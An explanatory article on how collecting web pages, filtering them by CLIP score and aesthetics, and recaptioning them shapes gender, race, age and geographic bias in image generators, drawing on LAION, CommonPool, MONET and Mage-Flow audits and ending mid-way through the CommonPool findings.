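# How the curation of web-scraped image-text datasets amplifies social bias in image generators

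## How web pages become training data for image generators

An image generator, or text-to-image model, produces an image from a written prompt. Stable Diffusion, DALL·E and Midjourney are well-known examples. Developers train these models on hundreds of millions or billions of captioned images, most of them from the public web, and the images they produce tend to follow social stereotypes. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) gave five open generators prompts that described people only as "a person", "someone" or "a colleague". Among images showing a clearly gendered person, the share showing women was about 88% for baby care, 8% for car maintenance and 2% for football.

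Stereotypes of this kind are on the web before any model learns from it, but it is harder to tell where they grow stronger. Web pages are first collected in an archive. Automatic filters then discard most of the material, and often another model rewrites the captions. The image generator is trained on the result, and some of its output ends up in later training sets. Any of these steps could increase the bias.

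### From the image tag to the raw pool

When an engineering firm puts a photograph of one of its engineers on its website, the page's code includes an image tag, which holds the web address of the image file and usually a short description called alt text. Screen readers read the alt text aloud for blind visitors, and search engines use it to index the page. Common Crawl, an organisation that has archived the web since 2008, copies such pages in roughly monthly snapshots of about three billion pages each. Dataset builders search the archive for image tags with alt text and treat it as the image's caption.

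Alt text is often a bad caption. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the million most popular home pages in which 22.1% of images had no alt text, and 10.9% of those with alt text had something useless such as "blank". Website owners also write much of it to rank higher in search results. A photograph of an engineer might therefore carry "engineer", "female engineer inspecting a turbine" or "best engineering services call today". The wording matters because it affects which prompts will later draw on the picture.

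Many of the image-text pairs found on the web never reach a training dataset. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) published the count at each step in *DataComp*, a benchmark for comparing filtering methods. They found about 88 billion distinct pairs of image address and alt text in Common Crawl's snapshots from 2014 to 2022, tried to download about 40 billion, and obtained 16.8 billion. Safety classifiers for obscene or threatening text and for explicit images then removed about 19%, leaving 13.6 billion. After removing near-copies of the images in their test sets, they drew 12.8 billion pairs at random, blurred the faces, and released the result as CommonPool. CommonPool has not been through the next, much harsher filter, so anyone can apply that filter and see which people it excludes.

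LAION, a German non-profit whose open datasets trained the early Stable Diffusion models, used a similar process but filtered less strictly for safety. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes removing alt text shorter than five characters, image files under 5 kilobytes, and duplicates. LAION filtered out illegal material but only tagged other explicit content, leaving users to decide whether to exclude it.

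Both projects released image addresses and text but not the images, so the datasets change as links break or site owners replace the images behind them. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) found that 9.8 million of the 12.8 million links in CommonPool's smallest version still worked. Two teams that train on the same dataset a few years apart therefore use somewhat different images.

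### CLIP and the similarity cut-off

Raw image-text pairs are full of spam, boilerplate and captions unrelated to the picture. Nobody can check billions of them by hand, so curators turned to CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. One half of CLIP turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other half turns a text into a vector of the same length. In each training step, the researchers took a batch of N pairs and computed the similarity of every image to every text. They then adjusted both halves to raise the similarity of the N true pairs and lower that of the N² − N false ones. Their batch size of 32,768 gave about a billion false pairs per step.

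The similarity in question is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Real CLIP vectors have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. In this example, the engineer's photograph has the vector (3, 4), whose length is 5.

- The caption "engineer inspecting a turbine" has the vector (24, −7), of length 25. The cosine is (3 × 24 − 4 × 7) / (5 × 25) = 44/125 = 0.352.
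- The caption "best engineering services call today" has the vector (12, −5), of length 13. The cosine is (3 × 12 − 4 × 5) / (5 × 13) = 16/65 = 0.246.

CLIP filtering keeps only the image-text pairs that score above a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.28, the filter keeps the photograph with the first caption and removes it with the second. Whether a photograph enters the training set can therefore depend on its alt text and on what CLIP has learned to associate with those words.

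Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) chose a CLIP score threshold of 0.3 for LAION-400M after looking at examples. Its successor, LAION-5B, used 0.28 for pairs with English captions (LAION-2B-en) and 0.26 for everything else, which removed around 90% of some 50 billion images. Gadre and colleagues compared many cut-offs and got the best results by keeping the top 30% of CommonPool by CLIP score. That cut-off is 0.281 with one version of CLIP and 0.243 with a larger one, so a threshold can only be interpreted if the model that produced the scores is known.

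Curators threw so much away because doing so improved results on the measure they had chosen. At the largest scale, Gadre and colleagues trained a new CLIP model on the whole unfiltered pool and got 72.3% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Training on the top 30% gave 76.4%. Adding a filter for images that resemble those in ImageNet raised accuracy to 79.2%, with only 1.4 billion pairs. Recognition accuracy is a reasonable goal, but it doesn't measure who is left in the pictures. When Hong and colleagues audited the filter, they found that it drops some groups more often than others.

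### The aesthetic filter, and filtering in 2026

Developers want the training images to be attractive as well as to match their text, so they add an aesthetic predictor, a model that scores how attractive an image is. LAION's first one was a linear formula applied to CLIP vectors, and Stable Diffusion's training used the subset it selected. In the early open pipelines, the explicit-image classifier and the match filter also relied on CLIP vectors, and Stable Diffusion 1.x used CLIP's text encoder to process prompts. If CLIP associates a group with the wrong things, the error can therefore enter at several points, and the stages will not correct one another.

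Two pipelines published in 2026 filter at least as strictly, though with different tools. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) describes an open dataset of 103.8 million pairs, about 3.6% of the original 2.9 billion. Nearly all of the reduction came from the first step, which kept only images of at least 512 × 512 pixels with an aesthetic score of 5.0 or more. This cut about 2.85 billion pairs from LAION and a similar collection called COYO to 91 million. Smaller sources and some generated images brought the pool to 121.1 million. Safety filters then reduced it to 118.6 million, and the removal of near-duplicates to 111.5 million. A last round removed small images, images from stock-photo sites and watermarked images, leaving 103.8 million. The pipeline has no CLIP filter of its own, but its largest source had already been through LAION's.

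Microsoft's image generator Mage-Flow began from a larger pool. The Microsoft Mage Team (2026), in *Mage-Flow*, cut roughly 10 billion raw pairs to about 1.3 billion by filtering and removing duplicates, and then went on tightening the thresholds while the model trained:

| Training stage | Pairs used | Lowest aesthetic score | Highest watermark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256-pixel images | 1.2 billion | 4.5 | 0.5 |
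| 512-pixel images | 600 million | 5.5 | 0.3 |
| 1024-pixel images | 300 million | 6.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 150 million | 6.5 | 0.05 |

The team used a different aesthetic predictor from MONET's, so the two scores of 5.5 are not equivalent. The images in the last stage amount to about 1.5% of the raw pool. The kinds of images that an aesthetic predictor scores highly have more influence at the end of training than at the beginning.

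Curators still have a case for filtering. Aubin and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter generator twice, once on the curated dataset MONET and once on an equally large random sample of the uncurated pool. The MONET version scored better on prompt-following, CLIP match and aesthetics, though the aesthetic score is close to what the filter had selected for.

The other large change since LAION is the reduced role of alt text. Four captioning models wrote new descriptions for MONET, from short phrases to long paragraphs, and the Mage team had the vision-language model Qwen3-VL write four kinds of caption per image. What a generator learns from the engineer's photograph now depends on whether a captioning model writes "an engineer" or "a woman in a hard hat", rather than on the firm's search-engine slogan.

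### How a generator learns from captioned images

Mage-Flow's training objective is typical of current generators. The system compresses an image into an array of numbers z and mixes it with random noise ε in proportion t, giving (1 − t)z + tε. The network takes this mixture, t and the caption, and predicts z − ε, the direction from the noise to the image. Training reduces the squared error of that prediction over hundreds of millions of image-caption pairs. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and follows the predicted directions step by step, guided by the prompt. The older Stable Diffusion models also learned to undo added noise, with a somewhat different formula.

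Under this objective, a model that fits its training data perfectly should reproduce the data's skew without increasing it. If a quarter of the training images captioned "engineer" show women, the model would draw a woman about a quarter of the time when given that same caption. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) takes its title from the conflict between this expectation and measurements that kept showing a larger skew in the generated images.

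### Three baselines and one formula

Whether an output counts as biased depends on the comparison, and the literature uses three.

Equal shares are the simplest. Any departure from half women and half men is bias, whatever the world or the data look like.

Images can also be compared with real-world shares, such as the share of women in an occupation according to US labour statistics, to see whether they match the population. The result can differ sharply from that of the first comparison. Girrbach and colleagues found about 9% women in images of computer gaming, and they cite research that describes the typical male gamer as more stereotype than fact. They found 3% women in images of lawn mowing, but surveys show that mostly men do this task.

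Comparing a generator's images with the share of each group in its training data isolates the bias the model adds. This requires access to the training data, which is why so much of the evidence concerns Stable Diffusion 1.x and LAION. The shares also have to be specific to the prompt. An audit of five million MONET images found roughly equal numbers of women and men overall, but the ratio among engineers could still be almost anything.

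Suppose 25% of the images of engineers in a training dataset show women, but a generator trained on them shows women in only 10% of its images of engineers. The generator's share is 15 percentage points below that of its training data and 40 points below an equal split. In a country where 15% of engineers are women, it would be only 5 points below the actual share, and a generator that matched its training data exactly would be 10 points above it.

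Bias amplification, without further qualification, refers to the training-data baseline. For one occupation, Seshadri and colleagues define it as

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images. With T = 25 and G = 10, A = 40 − 25 = 15 percentage points. The absolute values let the formula treat female-dominated jobs the same way: going from 80% to 95% women also gives 15. A negative result means that the generator has softened the skew. To get an overall figure, the researchers average A across occupations and prompts.

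The formula can miss a reversed stereotype. If T is 40 and G is 60, A is zero, so Seshadri and colleagues leave such occupations out. A job that is already 95% male in the data can score at most 5 points. Race needs a different measure because it has more than two categories. T is also uncertain because it depends on which captions one counts as being about engineers, and much of the dispute over amplification is about that choice.

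### Perceived gender and race

Almost every percentage in this field is based on perceived gender or race. Scraped photographs seldom come with a statement of how the people in them identify, and generated people have no identity to state. There are so many images that software does most of the labelling. Seshadri and colleagues ran a face detector, had CLIP classify each face as female or male, and kept only the faces on which it was at least 90% confident. Girrbach and colleagues cropped each picture to the person, so that a kitchen or garage in the background could not influence the result. They then gave the crop to a vision-language model with the options "female", "male" and "unclear". Its accuracy against human labels was near perfect.

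Perceived gender is a sensible measure of what viewers see, but a poor guide to who the people in a training set are. Nearly all the figures leave out non-binary people, partly because the labelling models rarely offer more than two genders. Ambiguous pictures are also left out. Girrbach and colleagues generated 3.2 million images and analysed 2.3 million, after excluding those with no person, no clear gender or a mixed group. Race is even harder to measure. The MONET audit recorded skin tone, which is not the same as race, on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists devised to describe how skin reacts to sun. Aubin and colleagues allowed the labelling model to output "unknown" and warn against treating its labels as the truth about any individual.

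Labelling errors also distort the measured amplification. If the classifier gets one face in ten wrong, equally for women and men, a true T of 25 is measured as 30, a true G of 10 is measured as 18, and the 15 points of amplification shrink to 12. If it makes those errors only on web photographs, which are messier than generated portraits, T is still measured as 30 but G stays at 10, and the 15 points become 20. Using the same classifier on both sets, as Seshadri and colleagues did, protects the comparison only to the extent that the classifier errs equally often on both.

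## The case that the web itself supplies the bias

The simplest explanation for bias in image generators is that they copy it from the web. Generators often exaggerate the gender gaps in labour statistics, so this explanation works only if web images exaggerate those gaps too. It also requires the gender skew in generated images to vary across occupations as it does in the training data. Researchers have tested both claims on a large scale.

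### Online pictures compared with text and the census

In *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues took 3,495 social categories from WordNet, a database of English words. The categories included occupations such as "doctor" and roles such as "neighbour". In August 2020 the researchers searched Google Images for each category, using fresh accounts so that browsing history could not affect the results, and saved the top 100 pictures. Three people judged the gender of each face. The researchers placed each category on a scale from −1 (only women) to 1 (only men), with 0 for an even split.

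For text, the researchers used word embeddings, which are vectors that a program computes from which words appear near each other, in this case in more than 100 billion words of Google News. A category counted as male if its vector was closer to those of "he", "man" and "boy" than to those of "she", "woman" and "girl". The researchers also rescaled these scores to run from −1 to 1, and could compare 2,986 categories.

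The gender associations of categories in pictures and text were moderately correlated (r = 0.5), but those in pictures were more extreme in both directions. Pictures also skewed more male overall, averaging 0.14 compared with 0.03 for text. The pattern held for Wikipedia and the film database IMDb, and for Google searches run from five other cities around the world.

The size of the gap between pictures and text is hard to interpret, because the closeness of two word vectors isn't a share of people. Comparing the pictures with US labour statistics is more concrete. Across 685 occupations, the average gender score was 0.08 in the statistics and 0.15 in Google Images, or about 54% and 57.5% men. The difference of 3.5 percentage points is modest, but in an average like this, exaggeration in male-dominated jobs can cancel out exaggeration in female-dominated ones. Guilbeault and colleagues also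 asked 2,500 people which gender they expected in each category. The pictures were only 0.025 more male than these expectations, while text was 0.084 less male.

A photograph of an engineer usually shows the engineer's gender, which a sentence can leave out. The Google pictures came most often from blogs and business websites, whose owners have to choose someone to show, and the researchers suspect that people prefer familiar, typical-looking examples. An image generator also has to show someone, and the person usually has an apparent gender even when the prompt doesn't specify one.

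Such pictures also affect the people who see them. In an experiment with 423 Americans, some participants looked up occupations in Google Images and others in Google News. All then rated how male or female each occupation was. Those who had searched for pictures gave more gendered ratings, by 0.06 on average. The effect is small, but it is one way stereotypes on the web could sustain themselves without any image generator.

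The same group next studied age, which can be checked against records. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) found no systematic age difference between women and men in the US workforce. Yet women looked younger than men on all five platforms studied (Google, YouTube, Flickr, IMDb and Wikipedia), across almost 1.4 million pictures and videos. Errors in judging age from faces can't be the whole explanation, because the gap also appeared among celebrities whose ages are public. Women were 6.5 years younger than men in IMDb's pictures, 5.4 years younger in Google's and 3.3 years younger in Wikipedia's. In production and service industries, women were the older group in the census in every year examined, but the younger group in Google Images.

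Text contained the same association. In GPT-2 Large, an early language model trained on web pages, categories more strongly associated with men were also more strongly associated with old age (r = 0.87). When the researchers had ChatGPT write résumés in 2024, it made applicants with women's names 1.6 years younger on average than those with men's names. In an experiment with 459 people, those who had found a picture of a woman for an occupation estimated the average age of its workers as 5.5 years lower than those who had found a picture of a man.

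A generator that perfectly copied the pictures in Google's top 100 results would therefore be more stereotyped than the workforce without adding any bias. But a ranking algorithm selected those results, and image generators learn from far larger and messier collections.

### Who is in LAION

The age pattern reappears in LAION-5B. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, sampled about a million image addresses from the English and multilingual parts of the dataset. Of these, 464,161 still worked, and they yielded 79,902 usable faces. Young women and older men were more common than they would be if age and gender were unrelated. Anger was associated with men and happiness with women. One classifier labelled 57% to 61% of the faces as male and another more than 70%, so the measured share of men depends heavily on the classifier.

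Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, went much further and labelled every person they could find in the older, smaller dataset. This is the group that had measured gender in the pictures of five open generators. Their copy of LAION-400M, downloaded in September 2022, contained 375.7 million image-text pairs, about 91% of the original. They labelled it in three steps:

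1. An object detector drew a box around each person, 276.8 million boxes in all. The researchers dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because software no longer agreed reliably with people about gender at that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.
2. Three vision-language models labelled a sample of 3 million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. From the boxes on which the models agreed, the researchers built a balanced set of 100,000. They relaxed the rule to two models out of three for some of the mixed boxes, which were rare.
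3. They trained a smaller classifier on this set and ran it on all the boxes. On held-out examples it matched the agreed label 97% of the time.

To train the classifier for race and ethnicity, the researchers first searched the alt text for country names and related words, such as "Korean" or "Nigerian". They kept a picture only if all three models gave it a label that matched the alt text. This happened for 33.5% of the candidates for "Black" but only 2.7% of those for "Latino". The classifier therefore learned from people whose appearance the models already associated with their group. It labelled 87% of held-out examples correctly, but those had been selected in the same way.

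Two people then labelled 648 images to check the classifier. Neither they nor the classifier confused women with men, though the classifier sometimes assigned a gender based on clothing where the people chose "unclear". On race, agreement between the classifier and a person was 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, nearly the same as the 0.65 between the two people.

About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women, so men make up about 55% once mixed and unclear boxes are excluded. About 28% of all boxes show White people, four times as many as show Black people, the next largest group. More than half of the boxes have no clear race label, so White people make up over 56% of those that do, in line with the 50% to 60% that Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found in LAION-5B. The true White share may be higher, because the classifier was more likely to label White people "unclear"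 than members of other groups.

An overall male share of 55% can't explain why a generator draws almost no female engineers. The associations between people and words matter more. Girrbach and colleagues collected the images whose alt text contained any of 63 crime-related words and compared the people in them with the dataset as a whole:

| Group | Change in share among images with crime words |
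|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

These changes are relative, so an increase of 206% means that a group with 2% of all images would have about 6% of the images with crime words. The count includes anyone whose picture is paired with such a word, whether a suspect, victim, police officer or actor, and an image generator learns from the pairing in each case.

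The tone of the alt text also differed between groups. Among captions that weren't neutral, 33% were negative for men, 21% for women and 40% for Middle Eastern people. However, a hate-speech classifier consistently gave higher scores to captions of women's pictures, and many of the highest scores went to sexually explicit text.

The pictures contain stereotypes even without their alt text. The researchers had a vision-language model describe each person and then looked for topics that were unusually common for each group. Weapons and the military stood out for Middle Eastern men, beauty pageants and pregnancy for White women, and management for White men. Some of these associations may come from the captioning model.

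### Whether the generator follows the data

With these labels, Girrbach and colleagues tested how closely a generator follows its data. They took 3,710 words from the social categories in the 2024 Google Images study and a second list, and kept those that appeared at least 100 times in LAION-400M's captions. For each category, they found the captions containing the word, kept the images that showed only women or only men, and calculated the share showing women. They then prompted Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, both released in 2022, with "A picture of a" followed by the category. They aimed to get 100 pictures of a single person whose gender was clear, in at most 500 attempts, and calculated the same share.

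The two shares had a correlation of 0.80. A straight line fitted to the points gave an R² of 0.64 for version 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4, where

R² = 1 − (sum of squared distances from the line) / (sum of squared distances from the mean)

CLIP models trained on LAION-400M gave similar results, with R² between 0.57 and 0.71 depending on the test images. This is the best evidence for the copying explanation, because a count of who appears beside a word predicts most of the variation between categories in how often the generator produces an image of a woman.

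It doesn't follow that 64% of the bias comes from the data and 36% from the model. R² measures how close the points are to a line, whatever the line's slope or height. In the invented example below, three occupations have 20%, 50% and 80% women in the training images, and four generators learn from them:

| Women in training images | Exact copy | Amplified | Softened | Shifted towards men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
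| 20% | 20% | 5% | 35% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 35% |
| 80% | 80% | 95% | 65% | 65% |
| Slope | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| R² | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The outputs of all four generators are perfectly predictable from the data, but only one generator reproduces the data. The amplified generator adds 15 percentage points of skew in the first and last occupations. A high R² shows that the data largely determines which categories come out more female than others, but it doesn't measure the size of the skew.

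Stable Diffusion does not seem to have copied the data's gender shares exactly. Girrbach and colleagues think the relationship is S-shaped, with the generator pushing those shares towards 0% and 100%. Many categories that were mostly women in the data also came out mostly male in the generated images. Together these patterns look like a mixture of the amplified and shifted columns, although fitting a curve instead of a straight line raised R² by only one to three points.

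The generator doesn't account for all of the unexplained 36% either. Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, for which LAION-400M is only a proxy. Some category words have several meanings, and real captions contain more than the bare word in the prompt, which can change the comparison considerably. A word can also become indirectly associated with a gender by often appearing alongside gendered words. On the other hand, some of the match may come from Stable Diffusion's CLIP text encoder, which was trained on a different web collection with its own stereotypes.

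High correlation and exaggeration do occur together. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) compared generated pictures with labour statistics for 75 professions. The share of men in the pictures followed the statistics closely (r = 0.87), but the generators exaggerated male stereotypes. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) found that gaps can be very large in recent generators too. Women are 48% of scientists in US labour data but 1% to 18% of those in the generated pictures, depending on the model. The average exaggeration of a few points in Google Images is much too small to account for this gap, though web pictures of scientists in particular may be far more male than the profession. Neither comparison uses training data as its baseline, so neither can show where the exaggeration came from.

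### Language and country

The transfer test was inconclusive for race because too few of the category words appeared with people who weren't White. That shortage is partly due to where the pictures come from. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) examined captions for 20 common things, such as houses, kitchens and flags, in three English-language datasets. These were Re-LAION, a cleaned-up version of LAION-5B from 2024; the 1.4-billion-pair dataset that the DataComp project filtered from CommonPool; and Google's CC12M. A language model picked out place names and matched them to countries using a geographical database.

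The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48% of the captions that mentioned a place, while African countries accounted for 3.8% and South American countries for 1.8%. A country's share correlated strongly with the size of its economy (0.82). In Re-LAION, the correlation with the number of internet users was only 0.34, so getting more people online may do little to increase a country's share of the data. These figures exclude the more than half of captions that had no clue to a location.

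A simpler count gives a different ranking. Girrbach and colleagues searched LAION-400M's captions for country names and found China most often, ahead of France and the United States. This count probably misses many American pictures, whose captions may name a city or state but not the country. It also doesn't measure how often a country's people are shown. Only about 24% of the images whose captions named China contained a clearly gendered person, compared with 36% for the United States.

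Some of this geographic skew comes from a curator's decision to use English captions. Among the Spanish captions that Basu and colleagues checked, South America's share was 26.4%. But including more languages doesn't remove every bias. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found that the multilingual part of LAION-5B was only slightly more racially diverse than the English part, and that it was more male.

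Geography also provides a counterexample to simple copying. When Basu and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion 1.3 for cars in India, it tended to draw old, dilapidated ones, although the real pictures varied widely. Across all the things and countries they tested, the real images were on average 2.7 times as diverse as the generated ones. Some of that difference may come from the short prompts, which often produced close-ups.

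### LAION-400M had already passed a CLIP filter

The main objection to the web explanation is that nobody in these studies of LAION looked at the raw web. The composition of LAION-400M depends on both what was online and what the filter kept.

The two are easy to confuse. Let r be the share of women among the raw pictures of engineers, and let p and q be the pass rates for women and men, meaning the share of each group's image-text pairs that the filter keeps. After filtering, the share of women is

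r × p / (r × p + (1 − r) × q)

Suppose an audit finds that 25% of the engineers in the filtered dataset are women. If the filter kept women's and men's image-text pairs at the same rate, the raw share was also 25%. If it kept 5% of the women's pairs and 10% of the men's, the raw share was 40%, because out of every 100 raw pairs it kept 2 of the 40 showing women and 6 of the 60 showing men. Both cases produce the same result, so an audit of the filtered dataset alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

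The same doubt applies to the crime words. If CLIP already associated men or Middle Eastern people with crime, the filter would keep more image-text pairs that combine those groups with crime words, and CLIP would have caused part of the increases in the table.

CLIP filtering is unlikely to have created the male and White majorities, which partly supports the web explanation. The Google pictures that Guilbeault and colleagues collected in August 2020, before OpenAI released CLIP, already skewed towards men. CC12M, which Google gathered with its own crawlers, has much the same mix of people as LAION-400M, with somewhat more White people. But Google's ranking and CC12M's own filters also selected images, and a similar overall mix is weak evidence about particular occupations or about crime. Separating the web's contribution to the bias from the filter's requires comparing the same collection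 of images before and after filtering, which CommonPool makes possible.

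## The case that filters for image-text match amplify bias

OpenAI trained CLIP on images with English captions and never released the dataset. When curators use CLIP as a filter, it gives high scores to pairs that resemble its training data. An equally accurate pair that resembles the data less can score lower. If the training data included few elderly women or few female mechanics, an accurately captioned image of such a person could score below the threshold, and the filter would discard the pair as a mismatch. Groups that were already rare would become rarer. Hong and colleagues, who audited CLIP filtering on CommonPool, call this exclusion amplification.

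### How pass rates change the balance between groups

The effect of unequal pass rates is easier to follow in odds than in shares. If a pool has N₁ pairs showing men and N₂ showing women, with pass rates p₁ and p₂, the odds of men to women after filtering are

(N₁ × p₁) / (N₂ × p₂) = (N₁ / N₂) × (p₁ / p₂)

Filtering multiplies the ratio of men to women in the dataset by the ratio of their pass rates. If men were already the majority and pass at a higher rate, their majority grows.

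Each further filter multiplies the odds by its own ratio. If 25% of the engineers in a pool are women, there are three men for every woman. A filter with a ratio of 1.15 raises that to 3.45, and the share of women falls to 22%. After three such filters, there are about 4.6 men per woman, and the share is 18%. The pass rates for a later filter have to be measured on the pairs that survived the earlier ones. Otherwise, when two filters reject the same pictures, the calculation counts the same loss twice.

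A stricter threshold also amplifies the effect of a small difference in scores. Suppose the CLIP scores of two groups follow bell curves of equal width, with one group's average a tenth of a standard deviation lower. A filter that keeps 30% of the higher-scoring group keeps 26.6% of the other, a ratio of 1.13. If it keeps only 10% of the higher-scoring group, the ratio is 1.20, and at 1% it is 1.31. The ratio grows because the same gap between the curves makes a larger proportional difference further into the tail.

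### What raises and lowers a CLIP score

Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) raised the problem in *Multimodal datasets*, soon after LAION-400M came out. They used CLIP to score captions against a well-known photograph of the astronaut Eileen Collins in her flight suit. A caption describing a portrait of an astronaut with the American flag scored 0.28, while one calling her "a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit" with the flag scored 0.31. LAION-400M's filter, which had a threshold of 0.3, would have dropped the accurate caption and kept the sexist one. For Barack Obama's official portrait, a plain description of a former president scored below 0.3, while a caption repeating the false claim that he was born in Kenya and held office illegally scored above it.

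Birhane and colleagues wrote the captions for these hypothetical examples themselves to show how easily they could produce such cases. The Collins example is also an imperfect test, because only the housewife caption mentions her smile and her orange suit, and that extra detail may have raised its CLIP score.

A cleaner test changes only the gender in the caption. In *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning*, Qiu, Dou and colleagues (2023) ran this test on 92,049 photographs covering 88 professions, 52 activities and 39 objects. They used CLIP to score two captions for each photograph, such as "a woman who is a dentist" and "a man who is a dentist", and checked whether the correct one scored higher. CLIP's accuracy differed significantly between pictures of women and men for about 55% of the professions, activities and objects, compared with about 5% expected by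 chance. It was more accurate on women for makeup artists and necklaces, and on men for miners and basketball.

This is good evidence that CLIP's image-text match scores depend on stereotypes. It doesn't show how many pairs a filter would remove, because a filter compares each score with a threshold, not with the score of another caption. A photograph of a male makeup artist may still pass with its true caption, but by a smaller margin.

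Whether the caption mentions gender also seems to matter. *DebFilter* (2026), which describes a method for reducing stereotypes in generated pictures, tests how well pictures match neutral, explicitly male and explicitly female prompts. Pictures that the method had changed to show women scored higher with explicitly female prompts, such as "A female sheriff". Pictures that still showed men tended to score highest with the neutral prompt. If web photographs behave the same way, a filter would keep more photographs of women whose alt text mentions their gender and fewer of those captioned just "engineer". The generator would then learn the word "engineer" on its own mostly from pictures of men, even if the total number of women had hardly changed. However, the test compared prompts for the same picture, so it doesn't establish that women score lower than men when both have a neutral caption.

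Unfamiliar surroundings lower the score too. In *Bridging the Digital Divide*, Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea (2023) used Dollar Street, which contains 38,479 photographs of everyday things in homes in 63 countries, with human-written labels and each household's income. With the larger of OpenAI's two commonly used CLIP versions, the average score between a picture and its correct label was 0.259 for the poorest quarter of the images and 0.295 for the richest. When they used the smaller version to pick out pictures of toilet paper, it found 87% of those from the richest quarter and 7% of those from the poorest.

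Some of the low scores are understandable, since a few of the poorest households use grass or newspaper as toilet paper. But a match filter can give an unusual, correctly captioned image the same low score as an image with the wrong caption. *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting* (2026) reports that choosing generated images by CLIP score also favoured typical examples on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures of animals and vehicles.

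### The audit of CommonPool

Hong and colleagues tested the filter on a real collection, the smallest version of CommonPool, which has 12.8 million image-text pairs. They scored every pair with the larger CLIP version and, following DataComp, kept the top 30%, or 3.84 million. They inferred which groups the pairs related to from words in the alt text, faces in the images, the language of the text and the website's domain or location.

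**Gender.** The researchers ran Amazon's face-analysis service, Rekognition, on 100,000 random images. It found faces in about 18,000, and they analysed the roughly 11,000 images with exactly one face. Images labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards. The ratio of the pass rates is therefore

1.639 / 1.421 = 1.15

The male pass rate was 3.8 percentage points higher, which together with this ratio implies pass rates of about 29% for men and 25% for women. The same change looks much smaller when expressed as men's share of the faces, which rose from 58.7% to 62.1%. Of the 12.1 points by which men exceeded half of the filtered faces, 8.7 were already present in the data scraped from the web, and the CLIP filter added the other 3.4.

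The researchers repeated the analysis with a second labelling method. They used CLIP to turn each face into a vector and compared it with the vectors of 597 people in the Chicago Face Database, who had stated their own gender and race. They gave each face the gender of its seven nearest neighbours and dropped it if the seven disagreed. The filter passed 847 of 3,070 male faces (28%) and 608 of 2,444 female ones (25%), a ratio of 1.11 (95% confidence interval about 1.01 to 1.21). The result agrees with Rekognition's but doesn't independently confirm it, because the faces are a subset of the same images.

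In CommonPool, girls outnumbered boys among people who looked younger than 20, and the girls' images passed the CLIP filter more often. Among people who looked older than 20, including those who looked to be in their sixties, men outnumbered women and the men's images passed more often. CommonPool therefore had the same age pattern as LAION-5B before the CLIP filter was applied, and the filter strengthened it.

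The results for race don't fit exclusion amplification. The method based on the Chicago Face Database classified 66.8% of the faces in the raw pool as White, yet Black faces passed the filter most often, followed by Latino, White and Asian faces. The filter therefore raised the ratio of Black to White people. This is surprising, because earlier tests had found that CLIP misclassified images of Black people as non-human more often than images of other groups. The groups ranked in the same order among women and men, though Black men passed more often than Black women (35% and 29%).

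The race labels are less reliable than the gender labels. On held-out photographs from the database, they were right 90.6% of the time overall, but only 65% of the time for Latino women. A high pass rate isn't necessarily good for a group, because it means that CLIP scored the captions as good matches, and stereotyped captions can also score well.

Alt text containing the words "homosexual", "lesbian", "transgender", "gay" or "bisexual" passed much less often than alt text with other identity words. This may be partly because sexuality is rarely visible in a photograph, so CLIP can't detect what the caption describes. There must be other reasons too, because captions mentioning Christians, Muslims or Jews passed more often, and religion is often invisible as well. CommonPool had also already been filtered for sexual content, which may have removed some of these captions before the audit began.

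Of the captions containing "woman" or "women", 61% passed, twice the overall rate of 30%. Much of this advantage probably comes from language, because these are English words and English captions passed 48% of the time. Captions that say there is a woman in the picture are also more likely to be real descriptions than search-engine slogans. The word can therefore have a high pass rate even though women's faces have a low one. For example, a photograph of a female engineer with the alt text "best engineering services call today" counts towards the rate for women's faces but not the rate for the word.

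The most relevant result for image generators is that a filter like this changes how often a word appears in captions that mention women relative to captions that mention men. The researchers collected captions that mentioned women or men, through nouns or pronouns, and looked at other words that appeared in at least 100 of them. For each word, they compared the pass rate of captions that mentioned women with that of captions that mentioned men. Captions containing "queen", "girl" or "valentines" passed more often when they mentioned women, while captions containing "technology", "career" or "person" passed more often when they mentioned men.

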